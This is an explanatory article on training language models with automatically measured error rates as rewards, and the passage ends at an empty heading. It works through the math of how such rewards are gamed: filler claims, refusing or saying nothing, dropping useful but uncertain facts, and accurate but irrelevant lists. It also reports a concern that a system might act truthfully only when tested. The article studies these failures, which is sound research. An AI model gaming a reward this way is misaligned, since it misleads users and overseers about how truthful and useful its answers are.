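# Training language models on a measured error rate: how the reward is gamed and where it fails as a measure of truthfulness

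## What does it mean to train a model on its error rate?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often contains false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to check a model's answers automatically, count the statements that fail the check, and use that count as a reward in further training, so that the model shifts towards answers with fewer detected errors. Several research groups have built training methods on this idea. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five methods meant to make models more factual, three of which score the individual statements in long answers.

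The reward in such training depends on what the checking system finds. That system can miss errors and flag true statements as errors, and it may not check whether the answer helped the person who asked. A model's score can therefore improve without the model becoming more truthful.

### From an answer to a reward

Research in this area often asks models for biographies. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected an answer about the mixed martial artist Glover Teixeira from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached. The answer dated his American citizenship to 25 November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020.

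To catch such an error, a checker (usually a language model with a search tool) first breaks the answer into claims, each a single statement of fact that a reader could check on its own. "He became a citizen in 2023" has to be rewritten to name Teixeira, because "he" is ambiguous out of context. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined contained about 35 facts in eight sentences, and about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

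The checker then sends each claim to the search engine as a query and reads the top results. It labels the claim "supported" only if the evidence backs every part of it, so a claim that names the right event but the wrong year fails.

Suppose the checker extracts ten claims from the biography and finds support for seven. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of extracted claims, the answer's factual precision is S/T, here 0.7, and its measured error rate per claim is 1 − S/T, here 0.3. Dividing the errors by words or questions instead would change which answers score well. The answer's detail level is S, here 7. In the simplest design, the reward is the factual precision, so this biography receives 0.7, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

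### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three published checkers supply most of the measurements in this field. One of them, FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits biographies into "atomic facts" and reports the percentage that a chosen source, normally Wikipedia, supports. Human annotators' checks gave scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, and they put its error in estimating a model's overall score below two percentage points. FActScore excludes prompts that the model declines to answer and does not measure how much an answer covers. Min and colleagues noted that a model could raise its score by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts.

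SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, so it can check topics beyond biography. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE as scoring answers by F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a rough form of recall. Recall is the number of supported claims in the answer divided by K, the number required for full recall, and is capped at 1. In the SAFE results that *HalluLens* cites, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

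VeriScore was developed in response to a complaint about the other two metrics. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's extraction step turned everything in a text into claims, including "3.2 is a number". It extracted four overlapping claims from a passage on Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, including that Longwood House is a place. Each such claim counts toward the total T and changes the rate. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a specific event or state in the world, skips advice, opinion and fiction, and checks each claim against up to ten Google results. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

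This kind of checking was at first too slow to use during training, because the original VeriScore code needed about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a project at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut that to under five seconds, which was fast enough to score a model's answers while it trained. They did this by running the extraction, search and labelling steps in parallel, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model spread over 32 GPUs.

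### From a reward to a changed model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training. The checker scores each batch, and the updated model writes the next one.

"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison, since 0.7 may be a good result for an obscure boxer and a poor one for a president. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the group's own scores supply the baseline. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, with four answers per prompt,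 the advantage of answer i is

A(i) = r(i) − (r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + r(4)) / 4

where r is the reward. If four biographies of Teixeira score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The update makes the text of the best-scoring biography more likely and the text of the two worst less likely. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores.)

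GRPO assigns the same value to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The checker identified which claim failed, but that information is lost when the labels are combined into a single number, so the update doesn't single out the citizenship date as the error. Either correcting the date or leaving the sentence out would raise the score.

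The other common approach works offline, using a fixed set of answers collected before training starts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, DPO, which needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model, without a reinforcement learning loop. For factuality, the checker's scores determine which answer is marked as better. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, scored them all with VeriScore, and picked the pair with the largest gap in factual precision. They required the gap to exceed 0.1 and the two lengths to differ by no more than about 10%. They limited the length difference because the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter, so a model trained on unfiltered pairs may learn only to be brief.

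Amatya and colleagues note that offline data become outdated, because the model changes during training while the pairs still reflect what it used to write. Online training avoids that problem, but it reinforces any new habit that raises the checker's score, so the habit becomes more common in later batches. When the designers did not want the habit, the result is reward hacking.

Most recipes include a brake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the average of

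r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy, often of the model as it stood at the start. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the two models' probabilities over answers drift apart, and β sets how much that drift costs. The textbook's reason for including the penalty is that a model trained on the reward alone may exploit errors in the reward. How much protection this gives is open to doubt. The measured rate is a proxy, a quantity that training optimises in place of the thing people want, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only limits how far a model can follow a faulty proxy, without repairing the proxy. The same paper points to recent large training runs that dropped the penalty altogether and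 still worked, though those runs concerned reasoning tasks, where answers are easier to verify than a biography is.

### Truthfulness as a standard for AI systems

The proposal to judge AI systems by their false statements, and to train them on those judgements, predates all three checkers. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set out a standard that developers, certifying bodies and courts of appeal for disputed statements might share. They also expected developers to use the evaluation as a supplementary training objective, which is roughly how the factuality rewards of the following years work.

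Evans and colleagues count negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The definition refers to likelihood because no one has a complete list of truths, so an evaluator can only judge how likely a statement is to be false. It requires feasibility because it would be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the available information supported, or for a mistake that no AI of the day could have avoided. The standard is what AI systems in general could feasibly recognise, since otherwise an unscrupulous company could escape blame by deploying a system that seemed weak. In their example, a sales system claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if other systems in the same position would have described the hats more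 accurately or answered "I don't know".

A truthful system, in the sense used here, states only what is true, while an honest system states only what it believes. Honesty is usually the more natural demand to make of people, but to hold an AI system to it, an evaluator would have to establish what the system believes. A developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system too opaque for anyone to tell. Responsibility can also be hard to locate in a large system, much as a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. The objection most relevant to training is that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A truthfulness standard prevents this because the evaluator compares the statement with the world, regardless of what the system believes.

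Judging a model's statements against the facts requires an evaluator who knows the facts, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions. They expected that to change, after which evaluators would need help from AI systems they already had reason to trust. Automatic checkers require a similar kind of trust, because when one language model labels another's claims, the labels are only as accurate as the labelling model and its search results.

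The definition also has a gap, because a system that makes no statements satisfies it perfectly. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers must also aim for usefulness. In a footnote, they add to the requirement that whatever a system says be true a second requirement, that it be likely to state any given truth when asked. They call their standard *narrow* truthfulness. Broad truthfulness would also require a system to be informative, to be open about the limits of its knowledge and to avoid misleading people with true statements. They chose the narrow kind because broad truthfulness is too vague for an institution to enforce as a rule.

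### Average cases, worst cases and rare errors

One of two measurements Evans and colleagues consider for grading a whole system is an average-case measure, which counts negligent falsehoods over a sample of inputs, per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. They recognised that a badly chosen measure could invite manipulation, and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. A plain average also lets many harmless half-truths outweigh one serious lie. To correct this, they suggest scoring each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and setting its penalty at (1 − accuracy) raised to a power a. With a = 3, a claim of accuracy 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.125 and an outright falsehood gets 1, so eight half-truths equal one lie.

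A worst-case measure uses adversarial methods, rather than a random sample, to find the inputs that produce the most severe falsehoods. Evans and colleagues doubted that any system built like current ones could pass a test of zero negligent falsehoods, since some input will make almost any neural network behave erratically. They proposed a weaker requirement that a system might meet on every input: it must not lie to defend a mistake it has made. An evaluator could test this by asking follow-up questions and presenting contrary evidence.

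The factuality rewards in use are averages, and an average over too few inputs can miss rare errors. Evans and colleagues point out that if a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, a test set needs at least thousands of inputs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of catching no errors, and a test of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. With 10,000 inputs, the evaluator expects ten errors, give or take three, so the estimated rate is still rough. Having people check those 10,000 answers would cost $40,000 at the FActScore study's price of $4 per answer. Automatic checking is not always much cheaper. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to have commercial language models evaluate 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, before they trained open models to do the same work.

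Many of the models in this research still make errors often enough for a small sample to find them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model that Chen and colleagues trained, had an average factual precision of 45% across six test sets, so a few hundred prompts are enough to find plenty of unsupported claims. The sampling problem arises once a model is reliable, or when the errors of interest are the few dangerous ones.

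A second condition applies at every error rate. The test inputs must resemble the inputs of real use, or the average won't reflect how often the model errs in practice. In VeriScore's results, for example, the small model Gemma-2B-it scored 60.7 on LongFact, a set of questions about objects and concepts, but only 4.6 on biographies. The recall target K differs between the two sets, but far too little to explain the drop. Chen and colleagues could not reliably pick out fact-seeking requests from actual chat logs, so they trained on synthetic questions that a language model wrote in imitation of real user requests and LongFact questions. Conversations are even harder to sample, because each input depends on the system's previous reply. Evans and colleagues worried that a system might behave truthfully with automated testers and lie to people. They suggest, as one remedy, checking the first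 few hundred conversations after release, with the users' consent.

### Measured errors, true errors and useful answers

The ten-claim biography of Teixeira has a measured error rate of 30% because three of its claims are unsupported. Suppose two of those three are true but no page in the search results mentions them, and one of the seven supported claims is false because the page supporting it is wrong. Two of the ten claims are then false, so the true error rate, the share of claims that are actually false, is 20%.

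Gaps of this sort are common. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the remaining 135, mostly because no result addressed some part of the claim. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, so 144 claims would count as errors, although the search results contradicted only nine of them. Nobody established how many of the other 135 were false. By definition, FActScore measures whether Wikipedia supports a fact, not whether the fact is true. A training reward built on either checker favours claims that are easy to confirm from the chosen source, which only partly overlap with true claims.

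Even a perfect checker would not measure whether an answer is useful. In the human version of FActScore, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, which lowered the score. But according to Amatya and colleagues, the automatic metrics FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore give the same credit to every claim that the evidence supports, including filler claims, which do not help to answer the question. A biography that states only that Teixeira is a person, that he was born and that he has fought professionally would have measured and true error rates of zero, but it would tell someone who had asked who he was almost nothing.

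## How does the way errors are counted change what is rewarded?

A biography of Glover Teixeira consisting only of filler can have an error rate of zero. Whether training would favour such an answer depends on how the reward is calculated from the checker's labels. Small changes to that calculation, such as dividing by the number of words instead of the number of claims, change which answer scores best.

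### Ten claims and four answers

Suppose a model can make ten relevant claims about Teixeira. Three, including the one about his sport, each have a 0.98 probability of being supported. Four, perhaps about his better-known fights, each have a probability of 0.80. The last three, including the date he became a citizen, each have a probability of 0.40. Assume also that the checker makes no mistakes, so every unsupported claim is false.

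If the model states all ten claims, on average 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.66 of them will be false, an error rate of 26.6%. Leaving out the three least certain claims lowers the rate to 12.3%, and stating only the three most certain lowers it to 2%.

The model can also lower the error rate by writing more. Suppose it keeps all ten claims and adds 20 filler claims, such as that Teixeira is a human being or that his fights had opponents, each with a 0.99 probability of support. The padded answer still contains every error in the original, and the expected number of false claims rises from 2.66 to 2.86. But the error rate falls from 26.6% to 9.5% because there are now 30 claims.

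Six ways of scoring these answers give the following expected values:

| Scoring rule | Three surest | Best seven | All ten | Ten plus 20 filler | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.86 | 2.66 | 2.86 | 0 |
| Factual precision, S/T | 0.980 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.905 | undefined |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Net score, S − 2 × false claims | 2.82 | 4.42 | 2.02 | 21.42 | 0 |
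| All-or-nothing: 1 if no claim is false, else 0 | 0.941 | 0.386 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 1 |
| False claims per 100 words, at 15 words a claim (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 0.64 | undefined |

### Factual precision

Take an answer with T claims, and let S be the expected number that are supported. Adding one more claim, with probability p of support, changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). The new value is higher if T(S + p) > S(T + 1), which simplifies to

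p > S/T.

Adding a claim therefore raises the score only if the claim is more reliable than the average claim already in the answer, and removing a claim raises the score if it is less reliable than the average.

A claim raises the answer's average only if it is above that average, which changes as claims are dropped. In the ten-claim answer the average is 0.734, so the three claims at 0.40 lower it and the four at 0.80 raise it. Once the model drops the claims at 0.40, the average rises to 0.877, and the claims at 0.80 now lower it. Dropping those leaves the three at 0.98. If one of the three were slightly more certain than the others, the highest-scoring answer would be that claim alone. Chen and colleagues at Meta describe the resulting shortcut, which is that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50 and is much easier to produce.

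Adding filler always raises the expected precision of these answers, because each filler claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, which is above the average for any of them. Even a claim with a 0.75 probability of being true would raise the ten-claim answer's expected precision. An answer made entirely of filler has the highest expected precision available, 0.99. Padding helps most when a model keeps its weak claims, because there are more errors to dilute.

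In a 2021 footnote, Evans and colleagues warned that dividing falsehoods by total claims creates an incentive "to make a large number of obviously true claims". They suggested combining several metrics. In the Teixeira example, reporting the number of false claims alongside the rate would expose the padding, because the number rises while the rate falls. Reporting both would not protect detail, because three claims score better than seven on both measures.

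They saw a similar weakness in calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a system is right. A system that assigns 90% probability to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one is perfectly calibrated, even if it chose the false one to deceive.

Real checkers reward padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect factual precision. In the Teixeira example, restating one of the 0.98 claims 20 times raises the ten-claim answer's expected precision from 0.734 to 0.898 without adding a fact. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples of uninformative and repetitive biographies. Its ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, its uninformative ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker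 model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training on uninformative biographies.

They also took ordinary answers, falsified roughly half of the supported claims, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough sentences appended, the corrupted answers scored higher than the clean ones. The models in these tests learned to pad from examples, so the results show that FActScore rewards padding, but not whether a model trained on the score would learn to pad without them.

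Factual precision is also undefined for an answer with no claims, since S/T becomes 0/0. FActScore leaves out prompts that a model declines. Amatya and colleagues give empty answers a precision of zero. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal with no claims as correct when scoring whole answers. This choice can affect the score more than any difference between models. FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues re-ran, produced a model that averaged 0.1 claims per answer on one set of fact-seeking instructions. Its precision there was 0.101 when empty answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were excluded. In a training reward, the same choice determines whether an empty answer earns the lowest possible score or the highest.

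### Counting errors, or counting facts

A reward could drop the denominator and subtract one point for each false claim. Each claim with probability p of being true then lowers the expected score by 1 − p. No claim can raise the score, so a response with no claims has the highest expected score. The rule slightly penalizes padding, but it also penalizes useful facts.

Rewarding the number of supported claims has the opposite effect. Any claim with some chance of being right adds to the expected score, so the padded answer scores higher, with 27.14 supported claims against 7.34 for the ten-claim answer. Rewarding an answer for the number of checklist points it covers creates a related incentive. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on such a reward wrote more complete answers, but also longer ones with more unnecessary or false content.

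### Smoothed precision and F1

Chen and colleagues at Meta divide by T + 1 instead of T in their reward to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes the incentive. The score equals the precision, S/T, multiplied by T/(T + 1), so it rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same, as Amatya and colleagues note. A single correct claim scores 0.5, while 50 correct claims score 0.98.

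Adding a claim now raises the reward only if p > S/(T + 1). For an empty answer this threshold is zero, so any claim is worth making. With the three surest claims included, the threshold is 0.735, so the four claims at 0.80 are worth adding. Including them raises the threshold to 0.768, well above the claims at 0.40. Without filler, the smoothed reward therefore favours the seven-claim answer, which is arguably the one a person would want.

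This result no longer holds when the answer contains filler. Adding two filler claims to the seven-claim answer raises the bar for keeping a claim to 0.812, so the model now gains by dropping its claims at 0.80. As the amount of filler grows, the expected score approaches 0.99. Padding therefore rewards the model for dropping informative but uncertain claims.

The full reward also has a term for relevance and one for detail. The detail term is a weight times log(1 + S), where S counts all supported claims, including filler. Chen and colleagues tried two weights. At the larger, 0.1, adding the first claim with a 0.40 chance of being supported to the seven-claim answer would raise the detail term by about 0.005 on average but lower the smoothed precision by 0.041, so the model would still do better to leave the guess out. Supported filler, however, would also increase the detail term.

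F1@K, SAFE's harmonic mean of precision and recall, sets a lower bar. As long as S does not exceed the recall target K, the formula reduces to 2S/(T + K). A further claim raises F1 if p > S/(T + K), which is half the current F1, so the bar can never exceed one half. With K = 10, the seven-claim answer has an F1 of 0.72 and a bar of 0.36, so adding the 0.40 claims now raises the score, even though each is more likely false than true.

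### A fixed penalty for each error

Another option is a net score, S − c × (T − S), which adds one point for each supported claim and subtracts c points for each unsupported one. A claim contributes p − c(1 − p) in expectation, which is positive if

p > c/(1 + c).

The bar is 0.5 when c = 1, about 0.67 when c = 2 and 0.9 when c = 9. The designer sets the bar by choosing c, and it stays the same whatever else the answer contains. With c = 2, each claim with a 0.40 chance of being true lowers the expected score by 0.80 points, and padding the answer no longer shrinks that penalty.

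Padding still raises the reward. With c = 2, a filler claim adds 0.97 points, while an informative claim at 0.80 adds only 0.40. Adding 20 filler claims to the seven-claim answer raises its score from 4.42 to 23.82, and the formula doesn't limit how many more the model could add.

A heavier penalty makes matters worse. A claim with a 0.80 chance of being supported lowers the expected reward once c exceeds 4, and a claim with a 0.98 chance does so once c exceeds 49. Filler, at 0.99, continues to raise the expected reward until c reaches 99. A penalty high enough to remove filler would therefore have removed every informative claim first. Because filler is among the statements most likely to be supported, a rule that depends only on whether claims are supported cannot remove it and keep the rest.

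### All-or-nothing scoring

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer receives 1 if it contains no errors and 0 otherwise. If errors occur independently, the expected reward is the product of the claims' probabilities of being correct. For the seven-claim answer, that is 0.98³ × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.386.

Each additional claim multiplies the expected reward by a number below one, so filler now lowers the score slightly and detail lowers it a lot. Errors in real answers often occur together, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name. The ten-claim answer's expected reward could therefore exceed the 0.025 that independence implies, but not 0.40, the probability of its least likely claim.

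Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this kind in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The reward is 1 unless a language model finds a contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, so "I don't know" earns the full reward. Wang and colleagues require every claim to be supported, and they subtract up to 0.2 from the reward when an answer contains little information. In the Teixeira example, going from three claims to seven lowers the expected reward by 0.56, so the shorter answer has the higher expected reward even if it loses the full 0.2 and the longer one loses nothing.

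### Errors per word, question and conversation

Words, questions and conversations, the other denominators that Evans and colleagues considered, each reward something different.

An error rate per word rewards adding text that makes no claims. If each claim takes 15 words, the ten-claim answer has 1.77 errors per 100 words. Adding 150 words of greetings, restated questions and general advice halves the figure to 0.89. Unlike filler claims, which have to be true, these words carry no risk of a new error. Phrasing the same claims in more words would have the same effect.

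Users supply the questions, so a model cannot add more to dilute its errors. But errors per question is then just a count of errors, which a model can minimise by saying nothing. The share of questions with at least one error is the same as all-or-nothing scoring.

Pooling the claims from all questions brings back the padding problem. Suppose a model makes ten claims about an obscure boxer, each with a 0.50 chance of being true, and ten about a president, each with a 0.95 chance. Its expected precision is 0.725, whether the claims are pooled or the two answers' scores are averaged. If the model instead makes 40 claims about the president, each still with a 0.95 chance, the pooled figure rises to 0.86 even though neither answer has become more accurate, while the average of the two scores stays at 0.725.

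If errors are counted per conversation, the model can lower its rate by making fewer claims in each one, since it has some influence over how long conversations last. Stating all ten claims in one conversation produces 2.66 expected errors. If the model states only half of them and the user has to open a second conversation to get the rest, the average falls to 1.33 per conversation, even though the claims and the total expected errors are the same. Counting errors per turn would instead reward drawn-out exchanges, since a clarifying question adds a turn without making a claim.

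### When answering a short question pays

Short questions with a single answer allow a cleaner calculation, because the model either answers or abstains. Let the reward be b for a correct answer, a for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns pb − (1 − p)c on average. That exceeds a if

p > (a + c)/(b + c).

Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the threshold above which answering scores better than refusing is zero, and any guess is worth making. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer from retrieved documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 80%. Wang and colleagues give 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so their model gains from answering whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being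 right. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues re-ran, has a correctness term that gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so its threshold is two thirds.

The threshold depends only on the gaps between the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each KnowRL value gives 1, 0 and −2, which is the net score with c = 2, so the two have the same threshold. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives 1 for either a correct answer or an abstention, so its threshold is 1. On average, answering never earns more than abstaining, and it earns as much only when the model is certain to be right.

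An error rate that counts only attempted questions behaves like factual precision, with questions in place of claims. Suppose the ten probabilities in the Teixeira example belonged to ten separate questions. Answering all of them gives an error rate of 26.6%, while answering only the three most certain gives 2% but leaves seven unanswered. Each added answer raises the rate if it is less certain than the average of those already given, so a model rewarded on this rate alone does best to answer only its most certain question. Amatya and colleagues saw a mild form of this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The method FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining more, while accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

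*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, tries to balance the share of all questions answered correctly against the share of attempted questions answered correctly, again by taking their harmonic mean. The paper acknowledges that a model scoring below 50% can exploit this metric by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The true threshold is even lower because, as with F1@K, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For GPT-4o, which scored 38.4%, that is about 19%.

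To close the loophole, Wei and colleagues proposed a fixed penalty for wrong answers, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined far more often, answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly. GPT-4o is ahead when there is no penalty, but a penalty of one point per wrong answer puts Claude ahead, with −7.2 points per 100 questions to GPT-4o's −22.6. All eight models in their 2024 comparison score below zero at that penalty, so a system that declined every question would have beaten them all with a score of zero.

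The threshold also applies to a model's actual chance of being right, which the model may misjudge. The models that Wei and colleagues tested consistently overstated their confidence. A model that acted on such inflated estimates would answer too often even under a well-chosen penalty.

### Incentives and what training finds

These derivations identify the answers that score highest under each rule. Whether training leads a model to give those answers is an empirical question, because the model is rewarded only for answers it happens to write, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting behaviour.

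The form of the reward also affects how quickly a model can learn. Suppose GRPO samples four answers, each with the ten Teixeira claims, and scores them all-or-nothing. There is about a 90% chance that all four receive zero, in which case none is above the group average and the update has nothing to reinforce. If one of the four were instead very short, it would probably be the only one to score 1, and training would strongly favour short answers. Under factual precision, the four ten-claim answers would usually receive different scores, so the update could reinforce the better ones.

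Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with a reward that saying nothing would have maximised. When the KL penalty was weak, the model raised its reward by writing overly short, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this. In their main results on biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

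## What happens to long answers when the share of correct claims is the reward?

In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, training cut the number of claims in biographies by more than half. Earlier factuality training often shortened answers too. Before 2025, most of that training was offline. Tian and colleagues (2023) and FLAME (2024) applied DPO to pairs of answers ranked by checkers such as FActScore. Chen and colleagues at Meta write that optimising for factual precision in this earlier work tended to make answers shorter and less detailed.

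In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also describe the models trained this way as overly conservative. Their own offline test was less clear-cut. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen by FActScore, and its recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, went from 0.503 to 0.502. But precision rose only from 0.532 to 0.538, so the training had hardly changed the model.

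The offline runs at Meta had larger effects. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision for each question. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers of similar length, which raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims per answer to 25.7.

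Matching the lengths prevented the loss of detail, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually preferred the starting model's answers. The trained model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred its answer, was only 37.8%.

### Adding relevance to the reward

The Meta team had already seen that an answer can be accurate and detailed but of little use. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer did well on both precision and detail because neither measure depends on the question. Chen and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

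For online training, they therefore added a term for relevance to smoothed precision and detail. The full reward is

r = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

where S and T count supported and extracted claims, as before, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the starting model itself is the judge. It writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two. With μ = 0.1, the weight used in the experiments, winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of smoothed precision.

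Chen and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO on about 4,000 further questions. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, but the reward depended only on the answer, except that output in the wrong format scored −1. They tested the results on six sets of questions, including LongFact, Factory-Hard and a set of 183 requests for biographies. Factory-Hard is human-verified, and leading models at the time reached only about 40% precision on it.

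They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed, a procedure known as an ablation. The averages over the six sets were:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
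| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that it had raised both precision and detail by including more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. They chose this version, which has no detail term, as their main model.

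Weighting detail heavily brought the problem back. With λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate fell below 50% even with the relevance term still in place.

The effect of the small detail weight is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Meta's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores, so it doesn't magnify such small differences. Yet precision rose by almost five points and the win rate fell by more than six. Chen and colleagues report one result per setting and no repeat runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

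### Why the model wrote more correct claims

According to the introduction to the Meta paper, a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter answers. In the ablation, however, the precision-only model made more supported claims than the starting model. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer because unsupported claims decreased by more than supported claims increased.

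This is partly because the smoothed formula divides by T + 1. A single correct claim earns only 0.5, about the same as an answer with the starting model's average of 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, so the model had little to gain from cutting its answers to one safe sentence.

In longer answers the smoothing makes hardly any difference. With the starting model's average counts, an extra claim raises smoothed precision if its chance of being supported is above 50.4%, compared with 51.5% for plain precision. Fairly short answers can also still score well under the formula. Ten correct claims with no errors would score 0.91, while the precision-only model's average counts after training give about 0.73, so a model that could identify its ten safest claims would score higher by stating only those.

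Safe general statements probably account for much of the growth. When training began, only about half the claims had support, so adding almost any well-known fact about the topic would have raised the average. In the Meta experiments, answers grew sharply early in training and then levelled off, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and then became more accurate and relevant. They did not count filler claims, so we can't tell from the table how much of the added material was padding and how much was useful knowledge the starting model had left out.

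Both kinds of material appear in a sample answer from the main model, which was trained with the relevance term. Asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the starting model invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a Bellevue psychiatrist. The trained model left out these claims and added the hospital's street address. But it gave the address twice and wrote that the hospital had "undergone significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city", which could be said of most old hospitals.

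### How much the win rate shows

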